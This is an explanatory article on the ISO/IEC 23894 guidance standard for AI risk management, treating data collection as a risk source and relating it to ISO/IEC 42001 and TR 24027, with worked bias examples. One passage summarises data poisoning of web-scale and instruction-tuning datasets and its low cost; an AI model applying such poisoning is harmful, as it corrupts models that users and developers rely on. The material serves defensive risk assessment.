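# Data collection as a risk source in ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance standard on AI risk management

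## What is ISO/IEC 23894, and what does it mean by a risk source?

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), is an international standard that advises organisations on how to manage AI risks. It is meant for anyone who develops, produces, deploys or uses AI products and services, in any sector. Most of the text covers how to find, assess and handle risks in general. The more concrete material is in three annexes. Annex B lists common sources of AI risk, including the collection of data for machine learning. The importance of that entry depends on what kind of document the standard is and on its definitions of "risk" and "risk source", which differ somewhat from everyday usage.

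### Who wrote it, and what force it has

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of ISO/IEC 23894 on 6 February 2023. The AI subcommittee (SC 42) of their joint committee for information technology (JTC 1) wrote it. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved the text in February 2024, and CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), numbered EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024, repeats the international version "without any modification". The national standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, had until August 2024 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. This requirement applied only to the standards bodies and did not oblige companies to follow the guidance.

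Nor does the text itself. ISO's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the advice in ISO/IEC 23894 runs on "should" and "can". Deussen (2022), in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*, was blunt about this a few months before publication: "Guidance only!", with no requirements and no basis for certification. Peter Deussen, a standards officer at Microsoft in Germany, edited the standard and was in a position to know. Certification needs requirements that an organisation either meets or fails to meet, and here an auditor would find none. A company can state that it follows ISO/IEC 23894, but nobody can issue it a certificate to that effect. (Those who want one turn to ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems.)

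### How it builds on ISO 31000

SC 42 took the method in ISO/IEC 23894 from ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, a short general standard for any organisation and any type of risk. The three main parts of ISO 31000 are principles (clause 4), a framework of leadership, roles and resources (clause 5), and the risk management process (clause 6). ISO/IEC 23894 has the same parts under the same clause numbers. Under each heading, it refers to the matching clause of ISO 31000 and, where SC 42 saw a need, adds advice on AI.

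ISO/IEC 23894 has to be read alongside ISO 31000, because it often adds nothing to that standard's guidance. Three of the eight principles in clause 4 carry only the remark that there is no specific guidance beyond ISO 31000. These are the principles that risk management should be integrated into all activities, structured and comprehensive, and customised to the organisation. In clause 5, eight of the twelve sub-clauses consist of a single sentence stating that the guidance in ISO 31000 applies. The vocabulary comes from ISO 31000, ISO's risk vocabulary (Guide 73) and SC 42's own standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989.

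Where SC 42 did add guidance, it was usually because of how AI systems behave or whom they affect. Under the principle of inclusiveness, ISO/IEC 23894 recommends seeking dialogue with diverse groups inside and outside the organisation, because using AI can bring in stakeholders nobody had considered. Under the principle that risk management should be dynamic, it notes that some systems continue to learn in use and that the law on AI keeps changing. It also notes that historical information about AI can be limited, which is a problem for a method that relies on the best available information. The additions to the framework are more managerial. For example, top management should name people with the authority to address AI risks, and should consider that staff can lose skills as a system increasingly supports their decisions.

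### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO explains in a note that an effect is a deviation from the expected, and that it can be positive, negative or both. An objective is anything the organisation wants to achieve or protect, from a sales target to the safety of its customers. Under this definition, the chance that a product will sell twice as well as forecast is as much a risk as the chance that it will flop.

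A risk source is an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to ...". An element can qualify without being a defect or having caused anything yet, and it may matter only in combination with something else. Calling an activity a risk source therefore means that it can make results differ from what the organisation expected and that someone should look at it, not that anyone has done something wrong.

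Engineers who work on product safety use the word "risk" differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for committees that draft safety standards, defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. This definition excludes positive effects and does not mention objectives. Deussen compared the 1999 wording of Guide 51 with definitions from several other standards and sorted them by whether positive effects count, whether the risk falls on the organisation or on people outside it, and whether the definition concerns outcomes or mechanics. Deussen uses ISO 31000 as the example of a definition centred on the organisation.

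If an AI system could injure a bystander, risk in the product safety sense depends on how likely and how severe the injury would be. In the ISO 31000 sense, the injury matters because it affects the company's objectives, such as safe products, a good reputation or legal compliance. Deussen confirmed that ISO/IEC 23894 relates to risks to the organisation, and that organisations consider impacts on individuals, society and the environment as part of managing those risks. Harm to outsiders is therefore considered through its effect on the organisation's objectives. On a strict reading, a company with no privacy objective has no privacy risk, at least until a regulator or customer imposes such an objective. SC 42 discourages this reading by listing privacy among the common objectives in Annex A, but companies remain free to choose their own.

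In a note to clause 4 of the text that CEN-CENELEC adopted, the drafters acknowledge the two meanings of risk. They observe that some international standards count only negative outcomes as risk, "for example, safety-related concerns", and that the difference "can often cause confusion" when organisations try to set up a risk management process. They do not explain how to reconcile the two. In the slides, Deussen offered the "conjecture" that the processes are comparable even where the definitions are not, and pointed to ISO 12100 for machinery and ISO 14971 for medical devices. That seems right for the sequence of steps, but two teams can follow the same steps and still disagree on whether a harm is acceptable if one judges it by its effect on the company's objectives and the other by the injury. Sellers in Europe will face this problem because the EU AI Act defines risk in the product safety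 sense.

### From source to consequence

Under clause 6, the organisation defines the scope of the exercise, describes its context and sets its risk criteria before it looks for risks. The criteria include how it will measure consequences and likelihood and how much risk it can bear. SC 42 adds an inventory of where in the organisation people develop or use AI. It also recommends paying particular attention to the individual AI project, as opposed to the company's overall strategy, because some AI technologies are complex, opaque and hard to predict.

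Clause 6.4.2 then covers risk identification. A comparison by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, matches the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 to NIST's own AI risk framework and shows the order of the steps. The organisation starts with assets and their value. According to Deussen, it should consider its own assets and those of individuals and society. For example, a trained model would be an asset of the organisation, health an asset of an individual, and clean air an asset of society. The organisation then identifies risk sources, using Annex B as a checklist. Next, it identifies the events that could follow and their outcomes. After that, it identifies controls, which are measures that keep a risk as it is or change it. ISO cautions that a control may not have the effect its owner assumes. Finally, the organisation identifies the consequences, which are the outcomes of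 an event that affect objectives.

An example unrelated to data may help distinguish these terms. One risk source in Annex B is the handover from an automated system to a person, who may have too little time or may not be paying attention. For example, a car driving itself on the motorway might signal the driver to take over shortly before a construction site.

- Risk source: the handover from car to driver.
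- Event: the driver, busy with a phone, does not take the wheel. In ISO's definition, an event can also be something expected that fails to happen.
- Consequence: a collision, which affects the manufacturer's objective of safety.

A warning tone in the cabin would be a control, but a control can fail, for example if the driver is wearing headphones. The risk source exists in every such car, including the many in which the driver takes over in time and nothing happens, so a list of past accidents is a poor guide to risk sources. ISO also allows an event to be a risk source, so a chain can continue beyond its first consequence. The collision may lead to a recall, and the recall to a hurried software update.

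In risk analysis, the organisation then assesses how serious each consequence would be, whether tangible or not, and how likely it is. In risk evaluation, it compares the results with the criteria it set at the start and decides where it has to do more. Deussen lists seven options for risk treatment: avoid the risk by not starting or not continuing the activity, take or increase it to pursue an opportunity, remove the source, change the likelihood, change the consequences, share the risk through contracts or insurance, or retain it by informed decision. The organisation also monitors and reviews the process to check whether it works and to improve it. It keeps records and consults stakeholders throughout.

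The option to increase a risk, which would look strange in a safety manual, makes sense only because risk in the ISO 31000 sense includes positive effects.

### The three annexes

All three annexes are labelled "informative", which in ISO documents means that they contain no requirements. Annex A lists objectives that an organisation working with AI should consider. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an introduction by the American National Standards Institute, gives eleven. Eight are qualities of a system or of the organisation behind it: safety, security, privacy, fairness, robustness, maintainability, accountability, and transparency together with explainability. The other three are AI expertise, the system's environmental impact, and the availability and quality of training and test data.

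Annex B has seven risk sources, each with a short explanation:

| Risk source | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | A self-driving car meets a situation that its designers did not foresee |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | Nobody can tell why a model reached a decision, or whether it will decide correctly in other cases |
| Level of automation | A person has to take over from the system and is not ready |
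| Risk sources related to machine learning | The system's behaviour depends on its training data, and so on how someone collected them |
| System hardware issues | Radiation briefly changes the state of a memory cell |
| System life cycle issues | Someone uses a tool for finding faces in social network photos to identify criminal suspects in surveillance footage |
| Technology readiness | An immature technology brings risks that the organisation does not know of or cannot assess |

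These categories overlap and vary in breadth. Hardware faults are fairly specific, whereas "life cycle issues" range from a flawed design process to the loss of expertise when an organisation switches a system off. Some sources can also create risk at either extreme. In Annex B, too much transparency can endanger privacy and security, and a mature technology can lead to complacency. The annex is useful as a checklist for teams to make sure they have not forgotten a whole area. It does not rank the sources or measure how much risk each one creates, so a team cannot use it to decide where to spend its time.

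Some topics appear both as objectives in Annex A and as risk sources in Annex B. Transparency is an objective, and a lack of it is a risk source. The availability and quality of data are also objectives, and the machine learning entry in Annex B treats them as a possible source of risk. An organisation can therefore consider its data twice in one assessment, and the two entries may conflict, for example when gathering more data serves the objective of availability but harms that of privacy.

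Annex C gives an example of how the risk management process maps onto the AI system life cycle described in ISO/IEC 22989. A project team can use it to see which risk activities belong to which stage of its work, though other mappings are possible.

### Revisions under way

In May 2026, ISO listed ISO/IEC 23894 at stage 60.60, its code for a published standard, and there is no sign of a project to revise it. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so a review would be due in 2028.

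ISO marked the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 for revision in October 2024, and a working group of its risk management committee, TC 262, is preparing a third edition. SC 42 has access to TC 262's documents because ISO lists it as a liaison committee. The new text is a committee draft, an early version on which national bodies comment. The comment period closed on 1 March 2026 (stage 30.60), and the draft was still at that stage in June, the latest status on record. It still has to go through a public draft and a vote, so publication before 2027 is unlikely.

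SC 42 cites ISO 31000 by year, and for dated references only the cited edition applies. When the third edition of ISO 31000 is published, ISO/IEC 23894 will therefore still refer readers to the 2018 edition's clauses and definitions, including its definition of a risk source, until SC 42 revises ISO/IEC 23894.

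## What does the standard say about collecting data?

ISO/IEC 23894 covers data collection mainly in clause B.5, the machine learning entry in Annex B. The clause has fewer than 200 words, and about 70 of them are about collection.

### Clause B.5 point by point

ISO/IEC 23894 says that the quality of training and test data directly affects how a system functions, and that poor quality can affect objectives such as fairness, safety and robustness. Quality in this sense is a property of the data set, so someone can check it by looking for missing values or wrong labels.

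SC 42 then treats the processes used to collect data as a separate source of risk, one that is "especially hard to diagnose and detect". These processes take place before there is a data set to inspect. They include choosing which sites to photograph, which web pages to copy and whom to ask for permission. Every record in a data set can be accurate even though the process behind it was flawed. The clause has three examples:

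- Data can become unrepresentative of the domain in which the system operates, which creates risks to business objectives.
- Sourcing and storing data can bring significant ethical and legal risks.
- An organisation that fails to secure its collection process is exposed to adversarial attacks, data poisoning and other manipulation.

The last point in B.5 is about systems that keep learning in use. Data collection never ends for these systems, because production data continue to shape the model, and its behaviour can change in ways nobody expected at launch. Checking the training data before release cannot cover what the system learns afterwards.

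SC 42 writes that data can "become" unrepresentative, which describes a data set that has gone out of date better than one that left people out from the start. The only consequence SC 42 gives for this example is a risk to business objectives. This matches how ISO 31000 uses "risk", but a team has to go back to the point about data quality to find fairness. "Adversarial attacks" is also an odd fit, since the term usually refers to inputs designed to fool a finished model, such as a stop sign with a sticker on it. SC 42 may be using it loosely for any hostile interference.

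### Why faults in collection stay hidden

B.5 does not explain why these faults are so hard to find. The main reason is probably the way developers test their models. They usually gather one body of data and set aside a random part of it as the test. The test therefore lacks whatever the collection missed, and the score estimates only how well the model will do on more data from the same collection.

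In an invented example, a manufacturer trains a camera system to detect people near a machine, and 95% of its images come from the day shift. The model is right on 98% of the day images and 70% of the night images, so its test score is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70%, or 96.6%. If the plant runs half its hours at night, accuracy in use is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70%, or 84%. Splitting the test results by shift would show the difference in accuracy, if somebody recorded the shift. If the manufacturer had collected no night images, the test score would have been 98%, and no breakdown of the results could have revealed the problem.

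Test scores can also mislead when test data leak into the training set, because the model has already seen the answers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists such leakage among the results of weak quality control during collection. It also says that poisoned data can be hard to spot by inspection, because the changes may be subtle and targeted. Testing does not reveal legal faults in the data, because a model trained on unlawfully obtained data can be just as accurate as one trained on licensed data.

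The difficulty is greater when someone else produced the data. ISO/IEC (2025), the opening part of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, contrasts machine learning with the situation that earlier data quality standards were written for. In that situation, the people who produced data were also its largest users, and they generally had a fixed purpose in mind. People who build machine learning systems mostly search for data that others produced for other purposes, so the person who knows that the night shift was left out may work for a different company.

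Clause B.2, on complex environments, comes closer to the testing problem. It describes identifying all relevant situations, and making sure that both training and test data cover them, as a great challenge. This is the annex's most useful sentence on how data collection can fail, but a team that goes straight to the machine learning entry will miss it.

### Passages outside the annex

The main text also mentions collection in clause 4. Under the principle of inclusiveness, ISO/IEC (2024) suggests that stakeholders can help to identify risks in data collection, in the source and type of data, and in uses where "the data subjects can be outliers". An outlier here is a person unlike most of the people in the data, so the model has had few similar cases to learn from. For example, a wheelchair user is an outlier in a set of street images where almost everyone is on foot.

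This advice addresses the testing problem better than anything in B.5. A test gives no information about people left out of it, but those people, or an organisation that represents them, can point out the omission. However, SC 42 offers the advice as one example of what stakeholders can contribute, and does not suggest whom to ask or at what stage.

The other recommendation is in clause 5.4.1, on the organisation's external context. When third parties provide training or test data, the organisation should consider who owns the data and what rights it has to use them. SC 42 places this under contractual relationships, which suits data that a company buys or licenses better than data copied from the open web, where there is often no supplier or negotiated contract.

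The same clause has two shorter remarks on the internal context. The first is that AI systems can place additional demands on the quality and completeness of data, and the second is that organisations should consider stakeholders' expectations of privacy and fundamental rights. Neither remark covers how to collect data.

### Representativeness

Representativeness is how closely a data set matches the people or situations on which the system will be used. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) defines it statistically, as a match between the properties of the sample and those of the larger population it represents. The choice of population matters because a sample that matches the residents of a country may be a poor match for the patients of one hospital. B.5 helps here by referring to the "domain of application", which directs attention to where the system will be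 used.

This is the only one of the three concepts that B.5 names. The clause does not specify how close the match has to be or how to measure it. SC 42 covered measurement later, in the second part of the ISO/IEC 5259 series, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), which has separate clauses on representativeness, balance and diversity. B.5 does not refer to that standard.

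Steimers and Schneider, who work at the German social accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, describe several ways in which a system's data can fail to match the conditions of its use. A system built to identify people in social network photos may not recognise workers in protective equipment, because it has no data on them. Data that matched at first can also stop matching. A new sensor with a different bias voltage, a change of season or different lighting can alter the incoming data, which the paper calls data drift. In concept drift, the inputs may look the same but the right answer has changed. For example, if a model judges how far an operator should stand from a machine, the right distance changes when someone increases the machine's speed.

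These illustrations from safety engineering make the mechanism clear, but they include no error rates, so they are not evidence of how often it causes harm or how much accuracy a system loses.

### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled them and how they were changed. The ISO/IEC 5259 series defines it more loosely, as information on the place and time of a data set's origin, proof that the data set is authentic, "or a record of past and present ownership". Because of the "or", a note of the download date could qualify even if nobody knows who assembled the data.

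Clause B.5 covers data collection only under the term "data sourcing". It identifies sourcing as a possible cause of legal problems but does not advise keeping a record of it. This gap is significant because such a record is often the only way to examine the collection process afterwards.

A recent copyright case shows how much can depend on where data comes from. According to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in 2024. In 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites. A different federal judge in San Francisco approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 per book for more than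 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them.

Legally, the fault lay in how the company collected the books. On Alsup's reasoning, it could have trained on the same books if it had obtained them lawfully. Testing the model would not have revealed whether it had, but a provenance record would have. Such a record would not have obliged anyone to act, however, and an organisation can know exactly where its data came from and still use them.

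The sum also shows that the "significant" legal risks in B.5 can be very large. B.5 has no test for telling such a risk from a minor licence breach, so an organisation has to rely on the risk criteria it sets for itself under clause 6.

### Consent

Consent, a person's agreement to a stated use of their data, is one of several legal grounds for using that data. B.5 does not mention consent either, so a reader has to infer it from the ethical and legal risks of "data sourcing and storage".

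Data protection law helps explain the reference to storage. Steimers and Schneider list the principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including that organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. They add that an organisation can break the rules without leaking data, by keeping them too long or being unable to tell people what it holds. Consent to collection therefore does not cover everything the organisation later does with the data. For example, someone who agreed to the use of a photograph in a staff directory has not agreed to its use in training a face recognition system.

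It may also be unclear whose consent is needed. ISO/IEC distinguishes the data originator, who created the data, from the people the data describe, and notes that both can have rights. A photographer can license a picture of a crowd, but the licence does not include the consent of the people in it. The recommendation on third-party data in clause 5.4.1 covers "ownership and usage rights", so a company could follow it and obtain a valid licence from the photographer without checking whether the people in the picture had consented.

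The Anthropic settlement is only indirect evidence here, because it concerned copyright and not personal data. The case does show that training can be lawful without consent, since Alsup found the training itself lawful even though the writers who sued had not agreed to it. Asking only about consent is therefore too narrow a legal test, and people can still object to a lawful use. SC 42 names ethical and legal risks together and leaves organisations to work out what to do when the two conflict.

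### Poisoning

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. Much of an organisation's exposure to it is outside its own systems, but B.5 attributes poisoning to a failure to secure the collection process, which suggests an intruder inside those systems.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five other security agencies, including the US National Security Agency and the FBI, summarised 2023 research on how cheaply an outsider could insert malicious or inaccurate material into large data sets drawn from the web. For many curated collections, about $1,000 would have bought enough control for effective poisoning, and for one, COYO-700M, as little as $60 would have been enough. A separate analysis found that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its content twice a month. These figures measure what was feasible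 and do not mean that anyone carried out such attacks.

In both cases, the weakness exists because the people who compile the data do not control its content. A company can secure its own servers and still download material that someone has altered. The agencies recommend tracking provenance partly for this reason, since a log of origins and changes helps identify where malicious data came in. B.5 lists sourcing and security as separate examples and does not connect them.

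Later stages of training may be easier to poison because they need less data. Gipiškis and colleagues point to instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on relatively small sets of instructions paired with desired answers. Fewer bad examples are then enough to poison the model, and the risk grows when developers collect the examples from anonymous contributors online.

### What a short list gains and loses

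B.5 is brief, even compared with similar lists. A year before the standard came out, Steimers and Schneider listed 14 characteristics of data quality, from accuracy and completeness to auditability and credibility. Gipiškis and colleagues, in their catalogue for general-purpose AI models, have four separate entries for faults in data and list poisoning under fine-tuning. They use "risk" in the product safety sense, but they define a risk source as ISO 31000 does, so a team can use their entries alongside Annex B.

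| Phrase in B.5 | Finer distinctions elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Data quality | 14 characteristics (Steimers and Schneider) |
| Unrepresentative data | Data drift and concept drift (Steimers and Schneider) |
| Data sourcing and storage | Missing documentation when organisations share data; accidental copyright infringement (Gipiškis and colleagues) |
| Unsecured collection | Web scrapes too large to filter; poisoned fine-tuning data (Gipiškis and colleagues) |
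| No specific entry | Labelling or merging of data by people who do not know the field (Gipiškis and colleagues) |

The last row is the clearest loss. If a software team without medical training labels X-rays, the model will learn the team's mistakes even if the images are representative, lawfully obtained and secure. A reader of B.5 could treat this as a data quality issue, but nothing in the clause would prompt them to ask who labelled the images. "Data sourcing" has a related problem because it is so broad. It covers copyright, privacy and contracts, so two teams can both mark it as done after checking entirely different things.

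Brevity also has advantages, since a bank and a tractor manufacturer can both use B.5 and it will not date quickly. Longer lists can become unmanageable. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, far more than any project team could discuss. They observe that many frameworks are meant to be complete and have overlapping categories, while others are short and leave things out.

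A long list can also be incomplete. Steimers and Schneider checked their draft list against fatal accidents and found that it lacked hardware faults, which they then added. They deliberately left out legal risks, so the single line in B.5 covers more on that subject than their taxonomy does. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend checklists to make oversights less likely, but warn that their own is not exhaustive.

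A longer list would not supply the thresholds that B.5 lacks either. Gipiškis and colleagues deliberately describe each item without saying when to act on it. An organisation that adopts their catalogue can ask better questions about its data, but it will still have to decide for itself which answers are good enough.

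## How does it work together with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC TR 24027?

SC 42 wrote all three documents. ISO/IEC 23894 advises an organisation on how to find and assess risks, such as flaws in how it collected its data. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, describes the forms bias can take and how to measure it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. It is the only one of the three that an organisation can be certified against.

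The three documents are loosely linked. A note in clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on risk management. Notes in ISO documents contain no requirements, so a company can use another method and still be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC TR 24027 is the oldest of the three and mentions the other two as standards in preparation.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

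CEN-CENELEC approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text. The most relevant parts here are three clauses on planning.

Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, on risk assessment, requires the steps that ISO/IEC 23894 recommends for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. The process must also give consistent and comparable results when repeated.

Under clause 6.1.3, on risk treatment, the organisation chooses what to do about each risk and determines the controls it needs. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk (what remains after treatment).

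Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for assessing what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. This impact assessment starts from the people affected, whom a risk assessment based on the company's own objectives can overlook. A note to clause 6.1.2 suggests using the impact assessment when assessing the consequences of a risk. A separate SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42005, covers how to carry out impact assessments. According to NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, the draft of that standard had a clause on data information and quality.

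ISO/IEC 42001:2023 also defines risk more loosely, as the "effect of uncertainty", without the words "on objectives". A note lets each organisation adopt a view of risk that suits its context, and lists the product safety definition in Guide 51 as one option. A maker of medical software would have good reason to choose that definition.

### The statement of applicability

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists reference controls. The organisation compares its own controls with this list to check that it has not left out anything necessary. It then writes a statement of applicability, which sets out the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. Reasons for exclusion can include that the risk assessment showed no need for the control and that no law or other external rule requires it. The organisation can also add its own controls.

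If a team's risk assessment doesn't identify data collection as a risk source, the team has no reason to adopt a control on provenance and can justify omitting one. An auditor can challenge the omission, but only after noticing a risk that the company missed. Clause B.5 of ISO/IEC 23894 is most useful here because it prompts the team to consider data collection before selecting controls.

The organisation's role also affects which controls apply. A hospital that buys a finished system might exclude the control on development data because it does not develop the system. It would then depend on how the supplier handled that data and how well the hospital checks the supplier.

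### The five data controls

Five controls in Annex A concern data. The table summarizes them and lists some of the questions that the audit firm Schellman raises about them in *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024).

| Control | What the organisation must do | Questions about collection |
|---|---|---|
| A.7.2 Development data | Define, document and implement data management processes for developing AI systems | How well do the training data represent the intended users? |
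| A.7.3 Acquisition | Determine and document details of how it acquires and selects data | Where do the data come from, who handled them before, and what rights apply? |
| A.7.4 Quality | Define and document quality requirements, and ensure that the data meet them | Are the data complete, and has anyone poisoned them? |
| A.7.5 Provenance | Define and document a process for recording provenance over the life cycles of the data and the system | Who created, updated, validated or transferred the data? |
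| A.7.6 Preparation | Define and document its preparation methods and its criteria for choosing them | How does the team clean and label the data? |

These controls fill some of the gaps in B.5. Provenance has its own control, and data preparation covers labelling, which B.5 omits. There is no separate control for consent, and the nearest match is the question about data rights under A.7.3. Schellman lists personal data alongside copyright there, so a team could again check only the licence.

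Four of the five controls are about processes and documentation. An accurate record showing that a company took its images without permission could satisfy A.7.5, although the company would still be bound by its commitment to meet legal requirements. The exception is A.7.4, which requires the data themselves to meet a requirement, but the organisation writes that requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 defines data quality as the data meeting "the organization's data requirements for a specific context", so a company with low requirements can have data that count as good quality under the standard.

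*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of AI risks for use in audits, reflects this difference between doing something and achieving a result. It links unequal outcomes for protected groups to the control that requires an impact assessment, but only as a close match, "because a harm and an activity are not the same kind of thing". A certificate is evidence that the activity was carried out, but it does not show that the system treats people equally.

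NIST reached a similar result when it compared its AI risk framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It matched the guidance on all five data controls to the framework's item on data collection and representativeness. For the item on evaluating fairness and bias, it listed only the guidance on impact assessment. If a company assigns bias to its data team and impact assessment to its lawyers, neither group may measure bias.

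### Two lists of risk sources

ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 use the same annex letters for different content, so a reference to "Annex B" can be confusing if it doesn't name the standard. In ISO/IEC 23894, Annex A lists objectives and Annex B lists risk sources. In ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A lists controls, Annex B explains how to implement them, and Annex C covers both objectives and risk sources.

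The risk sources listed in Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 are similar to those in ISO/IEC 23894. ISMS.online's *Understanding the Scope and Purpose of ISO 42001 Annex C*, a software vendor's guide, places environmental complexity at C.3.1 and technology readiness at C.3.7, which are also the first and last of the seven entries in ISO/IEC 23894. Annex C covers its objectives and risk sources in three pages, so a team that has both standards should use ISO/IEC 23894 for the explanations.

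Both lists are informative, so an auditor cannot fail a company for ignoring Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001. The company does have to explain why it ignores any control in Annex A of that standard.

### Kinds of bias that arise in collection

ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), is useful when a team suspects that its data are unrepresentative and needs to describe how. It defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. Bias in this sense is not always bad, since a classifier that treated every case alike would be useless. Data bias is a narrower term for properties of the data that, if nobody addresses them, make a system work better for some groups than for others.

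The report describes three ways in which the selection of data can go wrong:

- Sampling bias occurs when a team does not collect records randomly from the intended population. A face recognition system trained on one gender will probably recognise others less well.
- Coverage bias occurs when the population in the data differs from the one the model makes predictions about. An example is a model that predicts who will enjoy dramas, built on a survey of people who watch comedies.
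- Non-response bias occurs when people in some groups opt out of a survey more often than others.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A team can correct sampling bias by selecting differently from the records it can already access. Coverage bias may require a new source, and non-response bias requires finding out why people refused.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) matches the vocabulary of TR 24027 to that of the research literature. Researchers call a mismatch between the test data and the target population evaluation bias, while TR 24027 classes it as coverage bias. The same fault can therefore affect the training data, the test data or both. The paper recommends reading TR 24027 together with ISO/IEC 42001, which makes sense because TR 24027 has no requirements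 and ISO/IEC 42001 has no measures of bias among its data controls.

Establishing representativeness takes more than counting people. For skin tone, ISO/IEC also mentions the lighting of the images and how varied each group's images are. A thousand photographs of the same few people would improve the count but add little to what a model learns.

### Measuring the difference

TR 24027 describes several fairness measures. One of them compares true positive rates, and doctors know the true positive rate as sensitivity. It is the share of real cases that a system finds:

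True positive rate = cases found ÷ (cases found + cases missed)

To compare two groups, a team calculates the true positive rate for each and subtracts one from the other. If the difference is zero, the system satisfies what TR 24027 calls equality of opportunity. In TR 24027's notation, this is P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=n), where Y is the true condition, Ŷ is the prediction, and m and n are the groups. Someone who has the condition is equally likely to get a positive result in either group.

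Rates are rarely identical, so the team also needs to set the largest difference it will accept. TR 24027 calls this the delta and suggests choosing it before testing, but does not give a figure.

The annex to TR 24027 has an invented example of a bank that accepts a difference of up to 2 percentage points between groups. Its model approves 88 of 90 creditworthy immigrants (97.8%) and 89 of 90 creditworthy non-immigrants (98.9%). Overall rejection rates, at 12% and 10%, are also within the limit, and the annex concludes that the model "can be considered unbiased". But the model rejects all ten immigrants who are bad credit risks and only nine of the ten non-immigrants who are. The false positive rates therefore differ by 10 points, and the model would fail a test that included them. That gap comes from one applicant, so it is weak evidence about the model, but it shows how much the verdict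 depends on the choice of measure.

A company can also reduce the difference in true positive rates to zero by making the system worse for the group it serves best, so it should always report both rates as well as the difference.

ISO/IEC TR 24027 also gives advice on test data. If a single collection is split at random, the test set repeats the gaps in the training data. A typical safeguard is to take the test set from an independent source, which works only if that source does not have the same gaps. The report acknowledges that checks on the spread of the data are limited by what the evaluator knows.

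### Later standards

ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers how to treat unwanted bias in classification, in which a model sorts cases into categories, and regression, in which it predicts a number. TR 24027 already lists treatments, such as giving some records more weight or using different decision thresholds for different groups, but it also covers other subjects.

Control A.7.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 leaves a company to set its own data quality requirements. The company can use the representativeness measures in the second part of the ISO/IEC 5259 series to write them. These measures show how far the data differ from the population but not how much worse the model performs as a result, so a team still needs the error rates for each group. The fifth part of the series, on the governance of data quality, was still a final draft when CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European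 context* (2024) surveyed the field.

TR 24027 is still in its first edition, published in 2021. BSI, the British standards body, lists that edition as current, and Singapore Standards' *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026) adopts it without changes. It is unclear whether SC 42 plans a revision.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a company develops a classifier that flags possible cancers in photographs of skin. It finds 90% of cancers on light skin and 70% on dark skin. The company collected its images at clinics with few dark-skinned patients, so 5% of the cancers in the test data are on dark skin. In the hospitals that will use the classifier, the share is 30%.

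| Per 1,000 cancers | Test data | In use |
|---|---|---|
| On light skin | 950, of which 95 missed | 700, of which 70 missed |
| On dark skin | 50, of which 15 missed | 300, of which 90 missed |
| Total missed | 110 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 84% |

The company expects to miss 110 of every 1,000 cancers but will miss 160. More than half of the missed cancers will be on dark skin, although dark skin accounts for less than a third of all the cancers. The classifier is the same in both columns, and only the mix of patients has changed.

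With ISO/IEC 23894, the team would start from the entry on machine learning in Annex B, ask how it collected the images, and identify the choice of clinics as a risk source. With TR 24027, it could name the fault as coverage bias and measure the difference in true positive rates, which is 20 percentage points (90% − 70%). This difference is the same in the test data as in use, so the company could have found it before release by recording skin tone and separating the results by skin tone.

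The test would also need enough cancers on dark skin. If the test set contains 200 cancers, only ten are on dark skin. A classifier that finds 70% of such cancers in the long run has about a 15% chance of finding at least nine of those ten, and the gap would then seem to disappear.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to document its assessment and treatment of the risk. A common way to do so is a risk register, a table of risks with a person responsible for each. Suppose the company has decided to accept a difference of no more than 5 points. Its entry might look like this:

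| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The company collected images at clinics with few dark-skinned patients |
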